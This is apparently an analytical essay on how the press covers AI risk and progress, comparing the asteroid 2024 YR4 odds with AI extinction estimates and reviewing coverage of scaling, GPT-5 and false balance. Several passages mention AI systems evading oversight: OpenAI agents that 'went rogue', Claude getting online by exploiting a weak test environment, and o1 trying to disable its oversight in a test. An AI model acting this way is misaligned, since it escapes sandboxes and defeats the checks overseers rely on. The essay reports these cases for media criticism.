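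The 3.1% chance of impact given for asteroid 2024 YR4 was not a mistake. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position on many nights, but each measurement is slightly uncertain, so a range of orbits fits the data. The chance of impact is roughly the share of those orbits that hit Earth. If the asteroid's possible positions in December 2032 form a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with Earth somewhere on it, and all the positions are equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earth widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When the line shrinks to 10 widths and Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this kind of rise and fall as "expected and understood".

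A report on the asteroid 2024 YR4 was therefore hype only if it left people expecting an impact, not simply because the asteroid will miss. When the odds of impact fell, Michigan Public's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025) reminded its audience that astronomers had called this the most likely outcome. Readers could also work that out from the reported odds, since the chance of a miss was always above 96%, as Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* pointed out.

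The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 also happened to be 3%, but people arrived at the two numbers in very different ways. That complicates the argument that if a 3% risk to one city belonged in the headlines, a 3% risk to everybody belongs there even more.

NASA's and the European Space Agency's estimates of the chance that the asteroid would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% and 2.8%, a difference too small to matter to news readers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the tournament that produced the AI experts' 3%, an estimate near the top of the experts' range was at least a hundred times as high as one near the bottom of the superforecasters' range. Astronomers also knew which observations would change their estimate. They stopped observing for about a week in February because of the full moon, then used some of the world's largest telescopes and got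 an answer within days. Months of argument changed few minds in the AI tournament, and forecasters had no comparable observation to settle the question.

Human choices also make AI risk hard to estimate. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path by assuming people will do nothing about it. AI has no comparable starting point, because people build it and try to make it controllable as part of the same work. An estimate of AI risk therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do, possibly in response to such estimates.

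Estimates based on judgement can be reliable. An experienced doctor may estimate a patient's chance of recovery well without a formula, having seen how hundreds of similar patients fared. The astronomers also used judgement when they went back to the earliest images and decided how far to trust each position. Both can find out when they are wrong, but nobody who estimates the chance of extinction from AI has had that experience. Arithmetic alone doesn't make such an estimate reliable, because multiplying five guesses together still produces a guess.

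This is a reason to treat the AI estimate differently from the asteroid estimate, but not to treat the danger as zero. The asteroid coverage is a good precedent for reporting on a danger that will probably never happen, but not for printing one researcher's percentage as if it were a measurement. The same outlets could also report the end of the asteroid story, when new observations ruled out the threat. An AI warning has no such ending, so editors have to look for evidence that lowers the risk as well as evidence that raises it.

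### What extinction stories might crowd out

The complaint that extinction stories crowd out present harms is older than the September panic. Hanna and Bender argued in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, published in Scientific American, that good research and policy would concentrate on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others. Extinction stories could crowd out present harms in what readers worry about, what newsrooms publish or what lawmakers do, and the evidence is different for each.

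Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no clear sign that headlines about extinction made readers less worried about immediate harms, though they could not rule out a small effect.

Nobody seems to have measured whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms, and comparing their shares of AI coverage would be misleading. An outlet might publish 20 AI stories in a normal week, eight of them about present harms, then add eight about extinction after a researcher resigns. Present harms would fall from 40% of its AI coverage to 29%, although it had not dropped a single story about them. The space for the extra stories could have come from sport or celebrity news. If the outlet instead kept to 20 AI stories and cut those about present harms to three, readers would get five fewer. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count the stories about present harms and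 check whether reporters who normally covered them had moved to the extinction story.

The claim about lawmakers is the most important, and the evidence for it is mixed. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an AI apocalypse serves to "misdirect both opposition and regulation". But after the first major wave of extinction warnings in 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the claim better because it concentrated on misuse and loss of control, although its organisers said they did not mean to minimise other harms and thought existing bodies were better placed to deal with them.

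Lennard found it suspicious that the executives' warnings arrived just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because Coxon's resignation had started the discussion. Lennard's examples show that people can organise against present harms after years of talk about extinction. But that opposition may have grown partly because extinction had dropped out of the news by the spring. If opposition to data centres weakened after September, and weakened most where extinction got the most coverage, that would support Lennard's claim.

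A focus on what an AI system did can also crowd the company's decisions out of a story, even in a newspaper that covers every other harm thoroughly. Ball objected to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" because they made the software sound like the culprit. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich similarly complained that the independent investigation of the incident described the agents as though they were running research projects and did not describe the company as the party in charge. Mitchell blamed the company, saying "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." An editor can fix the omission by adding a sentence about who ran the test and which safeguards they had turned off.

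### The criticism that survives

The argument fails if it means that the press should not give extinction much prominence until the evidence is as good as it is for fraud or deepfakes. That standard overlooks how severe extinction would be, and under it newspapers would not have put the asteroid on the front page either. Bode's version also answers a claim about consciousness that Coxon and Hubinger did not make.

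A narrower complaint, close to Ball's, is that when coverage peaks and the audience is largest, some outlets present a personal guess as a finding and do not ask where it came from. This complaint is much harder to answer. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god," as Ball recounted in Prospect. Hinton had called such estimates wild guesses. Viewers would have learned more if Derbyshire had asked him what the number was based on and what would make him lower it. Two weeks after Coxon's thread, Linehan (2026) found in another Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that coverage of the debate still left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

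This criticism applies to hopeful predictions too. Ball complained that Demis Hassabis's forecast of an end to all disease within about a decade had dumbfounded drug developers. An interviewer who doesn't question that forecast makes the same mistake as one who responds only with "wow" to a 10% chance of extinction.

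## Whether coverage is too dismissive

A reporter who laughs at a forecast of catastrophe fails to ask what it is based on, as does an interviewer who just says "wow". At the end of 2024, Shakeel Hashim wrote that most journalists met any mention of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff", in *The media reckons with AGI*, a short essay for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of news. He complained that they took human-level AI for a marketing stunt or a science-fiction fantasy, while the people building it sincerely expected to succeed.

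### The case for more coverage

Hashim compared AGI with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and potentially catastrophic. For decades afterwards, in Hashim's account, journalists presented the subject as a dispute between two sides, and the public took it less seriously than it should have. He asked newsrooms to stop describing talk of AGI as marketing, to greatly expand their AI coverage, and to examine what a world with AGI would be like, including how the police and armies would use it. He warned that otherwise a few companies would make decisions for everyone.

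Hashim gave no figures for how many journalists scoff, and he worked for the Tarbell Center, which pays for AI reporters. But his claim that newsrooms lack the staff is plausible, because a funder hears about stories that editors want but can't afford. Some errors in the 2026 coverage also support it. A specialist with time to read both companies' reports would probably not have written that Claude got online by exploiting a weak test environment, as OpenAI's models had. It is much harder to tell whether reporters dismiss AGI more often than they exaggerate it. Extinction was a small part of AI news in the years researchers have studied, but that may be because editors had little new to report about it.

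Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and presents a podcast with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, made a similar complaint about AI's critics in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in December 2024. He divided them into people outside the industry, who thought AI was "fake and sucks", and people who worked on it, who thought it was "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second group, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

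Newton accused the first camp of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raised the ceiling. The floor is the easiest task a model still gets wrong, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", and the ceiling is the hardest task it can do. A reader who hears about only one will misjudge the model. Newton's example was Gary Marcus, who had published problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed and GPT-4 later solved in full. Marcus replied that developers may have trained newer models on those exact problems, and that the models still fail on slight variations. A reporter can check this in an afternoon by writing some variations.

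In March 2025, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* (Roose, 2025) predicted that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would then argue about whether it was "real" AGI. Both happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived and Shane Legg disagreed. But it is easier to predict when a company will claim to have AGI than when AGI will arrive.

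His colleague Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, on his podcast that month. According to the description of the New York Times episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, AGI was arriving "in just a couple of years". The next sentence, "That's what people tell me", showed that Klein was passing on a belief. The title presented that belief as something the government knew, though nobody in government could have known it.

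Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker made the case that depends least on a forecast. In the April 2025 WNYC Studios radio programme *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, he said there wasn't enough discussion of AI. He described one future in which AI learns to improve itself and people have little chance to intervene, and another in which the technology develops slowly enough for them to pass laws about it. He wanted teachers and parents to start saying what machines should not do in schools, since his own school district hadn't discussed banning phones until 2025. His advice is sound whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never, because schools have to decide about AI tutors either way.

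Similar complaints continued in 2026. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote in February that public debate about AI was overdue. The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) complained that cultural commentators had adopted "a vocabulary of scepticism" that explained very little. The column repeated a remark by Joshua Batson, a mathematician at Anthropic, that new employees who spend two weeks with Claude say they had no idea what it could do. If so, the news hadn't prepared them, though people who join Anthropic may be more easily impressed by AI than most.

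Fortune (2026) reported that the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 1983 and, by his own account, completely missed the significance of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Anecdotes like this are a poor guide to how often scepticism is a mistake, because reporters seldom write about ignoring inventions that later failed.

### What the sceptics replied

Newton's division into two camps annoyed many of the people he had put in the first. Benjamin Riley, whose reply Willison (2024) summarised, counted at least nine kinds of AI sceptic. Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, called the choice between the camps false, since many sceptics think AI is dangerous partly because it works badly, as when a chatbot invents medical advice. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, accepted that AI was real but thought companies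 had manufactured the hype.

Max Read denied that journalists were underestimating AI. He told CJR that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics", and that writers like Roose were probably reacting to hostile replies on social media. In an essay the month before, Read had looked for the people these columns were answering. Newton had named Marcus but admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", and Klein had named nobody. This is a good reply to the columnists but less effective against Hashim, who was describing what journalists say when someone raises the subject. A critic who looks at published work can't see the stories that editors turned down.

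Above all, Read wanted writers to say exactly what they mean by AGI. He pointed out that a writer who says it is coming soon may mean that engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence, that computers will take over office jobs, or that AI companies will stop losing money. An office worker might retrain after a warning about jobs, but could do nothing useful about a superintelligence and could ignore the companies' finances. Read also objected to the idea that AGI will arrive in a single moment, like Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch, because people waiting for that moment may overlook changes already under way.

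Roose and Klein did define the term, as AI that can do, or beat humans at, almost any cognitive task. But neither gave a test for "almost", and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed how much room that leaves for disagreement. Roose expected such disputes to be mostly unimportant because very powerful AI would exist whatever people called it, but they matter to readers who want to know which jobs the AI can do.

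Read was less careful about the pace of progress. He wrote in March 2025 that there was growing evidence that AI's capabilities were improving more slowly. Marcus went further that week in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, where he saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. That forecast runs until March 2028, but it looks far too confident now that Legg gives minimal AGI better than even odds before then. Marcus's other complaint holds up better. Klein and his guest discussed what the government should do about imminent AGI without seriously considering that it might not be imminent, and they never mentioned OpenAI's disappointing new model, GPT-4.5.

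### The "wall" of November 2024

That model had been in the news for months under the name Orion. Until then, AI companies had improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. They called the steady gains from this method "scaling laws", though these are observed patterns rather than laws of nature. In November 2024 three news organisations reported that the gains were shrinking.

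The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV republished, added that Orion had struggled with programming questions it hadn't seen in training, that Google's next model was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, a Reuters story (Hu and Tong, 2024), quoted Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, had "plateaued".

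These reports relied heavily on unnamed employees, but later events confirmed what they said about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which matched the "early next year" that Bloomberg's source had expected. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as the older GPT-4o, and many early users found it worse at mathematics than other models OpenAI had already released.

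AI kept improving, but by a different method. On 20 December 2024, about five weeks after Bloomberg's story, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%. Instead of relying on a larger model, it did much more computing on each question, apparently by trying many chains of reasoning. The cheaper version cost about $26 a puzzle, compared with $5 for a person, and OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public puzzles. ARC Prize still called the result a genuine breakthrough, though it wrote that o3 was not AGI. It also wrote that nobody could have got these results by enlarging the old models.

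The November reports were right about the old method, but a reader who concluded that AI had stopped improving was wrong within weeks. Hu and Tong made that conclusion hard to reach by describing the new method at length and mentioning a "new path" in the headline. Newton wrote in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* that such reports were apparently accurate but "easily misread".

Some writers misread the reports of a slowdown. TechRadar's *The AI rocketship may be running on fumes* advised readers, "Don't hold your breath for major AI upgrades from OpenAI and Google", a forecast that o3 refuted before Christmas. Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, read the same Bloomberg story and guessed that the slowdown was "probably just more of a temporary plateau". His forecast was better, and he hedged it.

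### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and much of the coverage was unflattering. City AM's *ChatGPT-5 launch took the shine off OpenAI* described the model as capable and more reliable but well short of expectations, and said the presentation included misleading graphs that critics called "chart crimes". Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* mentioned that more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get the previous model back. Altman eventually admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported that admission alongside his January prediction that AI agents would "materially change the output of companies" that year.

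All of this was fair reporting about a product and the man who sold it, and later events don't make it wrong. But other articles used the product to judge the whole field. New Scientist's headline was "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which disputed the claim. Calcalist (2025) asked whether generative models were already nearing their limits, and Newport asked whether AI would get much better at all. These were reasonable questions, but a question in a headline can leave readers with the same impression as a forecast, even though the writer hasn't made one.

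Understanding AI judged GPT-5 to be as good as or better than any other model available that August, though it didn't lead on every test. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from ARC Prize, it scored 9.9% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*.

The step up to GPT-5 looked small partly because OpenAI had released o3 to the public only four months earlier. Suppose models gain two points a month on some test. A company that waits two years between releases will announce a jump of 48 points, while one that waits four months will announce a jump of eight, though both are progressing equally fast. To measure the pace, a reporter has to compare models that came out a fixed time apart. Dean Ball, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-5*, did this and thought that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

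The forecasts of a slowdown did badly. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz reported. Critics who called GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025 were still right about that model, but they were wrong if they took it as a sign that AI was levelling off.

### The "hype correction" of December 2025

Four months after the launch, MIT Technology Review published a series called "Hype Correction" to reset readers' expectations of AI. In its main article, Will Douglas Heaven wrote that the heads of the leading companies had made promises they could not keep, including that generative AI would replace white-collar workers and make scientific discoveries. He also thought it had become obvious that large language models were not the way to AGI.

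The complaint about promises was fair when he wrote it, because the best AI agents were still failing nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. A year later, results on the two promises differed. AI had made discoveries in mathematics, including the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, but it had not replaced white-collar workers. Even the best agent still fell short on more than half of the freelance projects.

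Heaven's remark about language models was a forecast, and "obvious" was the wrong word for it. Nine months later, people who knew the field well were arguing over whether a successor to those models was already AGI. Legg and others thought it was not, so Heaven may still turn out to be right. But sceptics' forecasts need the same details as anyone else's, including a date, a definition and some idea of what would prove them wrong.

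### Two mistaken inferences

Sceptics' bad forecasts have encouraged some people to conclude, wrongly, that the warnings must be right. For humanity to go extinct, a highly capable AI system would also need a goal incompatible with human survival, and people would have to fail to stop it. Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI becomes capable enough to overpower humanity at 50%, the chance that such a system would have a lethal goal at 20%, and the chance that people would then fail to stop it at 25%. The risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5%. If new results convince the reader that AI will certainly become that capable, the risk doubles to 5%. The reader then has good reason to pay more attention, but should still think extinction very unlikely.

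The other two numbers might also change. A more capable system could be harder to stop, or it could help people build better safeguards, but each of these claims needs a separate argument.

Newton's phrase "real and dangerous" also joins two claims that need different evidence. AI's hundreds of millions of users show that it is real in his sense, a product people want, but not that it is dangerous. As evidence of danger, he quoted Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, but the total doesn't show how many involved AI. He also cited a test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight 5% of the time, and he fairly noted that OpenAI had given the model free rein to be devious.

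Reporters also need to separate the different claims sceptics make. In a post on the website of NEPC, an education research centre, a writer complained that Roose had "neatly welded together" the views that chatbots don't really think and that AI will soon fade away. The writer held the first view but considered the second unlikely. ChatGPT's popularity refutes the second view, but it doesn't show that chatbots think.

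Coverage can also be too dismissive, arguing that the latest warning must be false because earlier ones did not come true. Calcalist came close to this when it suggested that people need not fear GPT-5 because its abilities were unimpressive, rather than because of any safeguards against the nightmares OpenAI had warned of. That may be a fair description of GPT-5, but the worst warnings were about systems that nobody had built yet.

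If officials have warned a village of a flood ten times and no flood has followed, the villagers can reasonably discount the eleventh warning, because floods recur and the warnings can be checked against them. Human extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to look back, so anyone who reviews past warnings of it will find that none has come true, whether the world was safe or lucky.

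Even a long quiet period is only weak evidence against a moderate risk. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI poses no risk of extinction and that it poses a 10% risk per decade. If a decade passes without extinction, the probability that the 10% figure is right falls only from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%.

Failed predictions still count against the people who made them. Read quoted a claim from the early excitement about ChatGPT that AI would "nuke the bottom third of performers" in computer-based jobs within 24 months. That did not happen, and readers should trust that forecaster less. Many warnings of extinction also include earlier steps that people can check for before it is too late, such as models deceiving their testers or escaping a sealed environment. A reporter can learn much more from whether those steps have happened than from the fact that humanity has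 survived so far.

### False balance

Hashim accused climate reporters of what critics call false balance, giving two sides equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. His comparison with AI coverage only partly holds. Climate scientists had temperature records and a physical theory of why the planet was warming, and they came to agree about the cause. AI researchers have no such agreement about when AGI will arrive or whether it will kill anyone, so a story that quoted only people who expect catastrophe would be just as misleading, because it would imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

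Some questions about AI have settled answers, such as whether it can do original mathematics or people use it to make fake nude images. News stories that give doubters equal space on these questions mislead readers into thinking that experts disagree.

Quoting one believer and one sceptic is useful when both address the same claim and give reasons. If the claim is that larger models will keep improving, one might point to the gains of the past decade and the other to a shortage of new training data, and readers could follow the argument. The format fails when the two are answering different questions. If a believer says that AI could become uncontrollable by 2035 and a sceptic replies that today's chatbots invent facts, both may be right, but readers will think they were debating the same question.

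Pairing opposing views also fails when an editor picks the two most quotable people. Setting Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.99% chance of doom beside a flat denial leaves out the many researchers whose estimates lie in between. Editors often cast Gary Marcus as the sceptic in such pairings, which can give the false impression that he sees nothing to worry about. He doubts that language models will lead to AGI soon, but he expects AGI to arrive eventually and wants a dedicated regulator for AI.

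When experts are truly divided, a reporter can say roughly how they divide, using a survey if a good one exists, and then identify the source of their disagreement, which is more useful to readers than another pair of percentages. For example, two people who disagree about extinction may agree about how capable AI will become and differ only on whether anyone could switch it off.

The reporter can also ask both sides what they expect to see within a year if they are right. When the reports of a wall appeared, Altman posted "There is no wall", which included no prediction that anyone could check. Amodei gave a more useful answer. He said he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but wasn't certain, and that running out of data was one thing that could derail progress. A reporter could have asked him and Marcus how well the next models would do on a particular test, printed both answers and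 returned to them when the models came out. An outlet that reported a wall in November 2024 should also have covered o3 that December.
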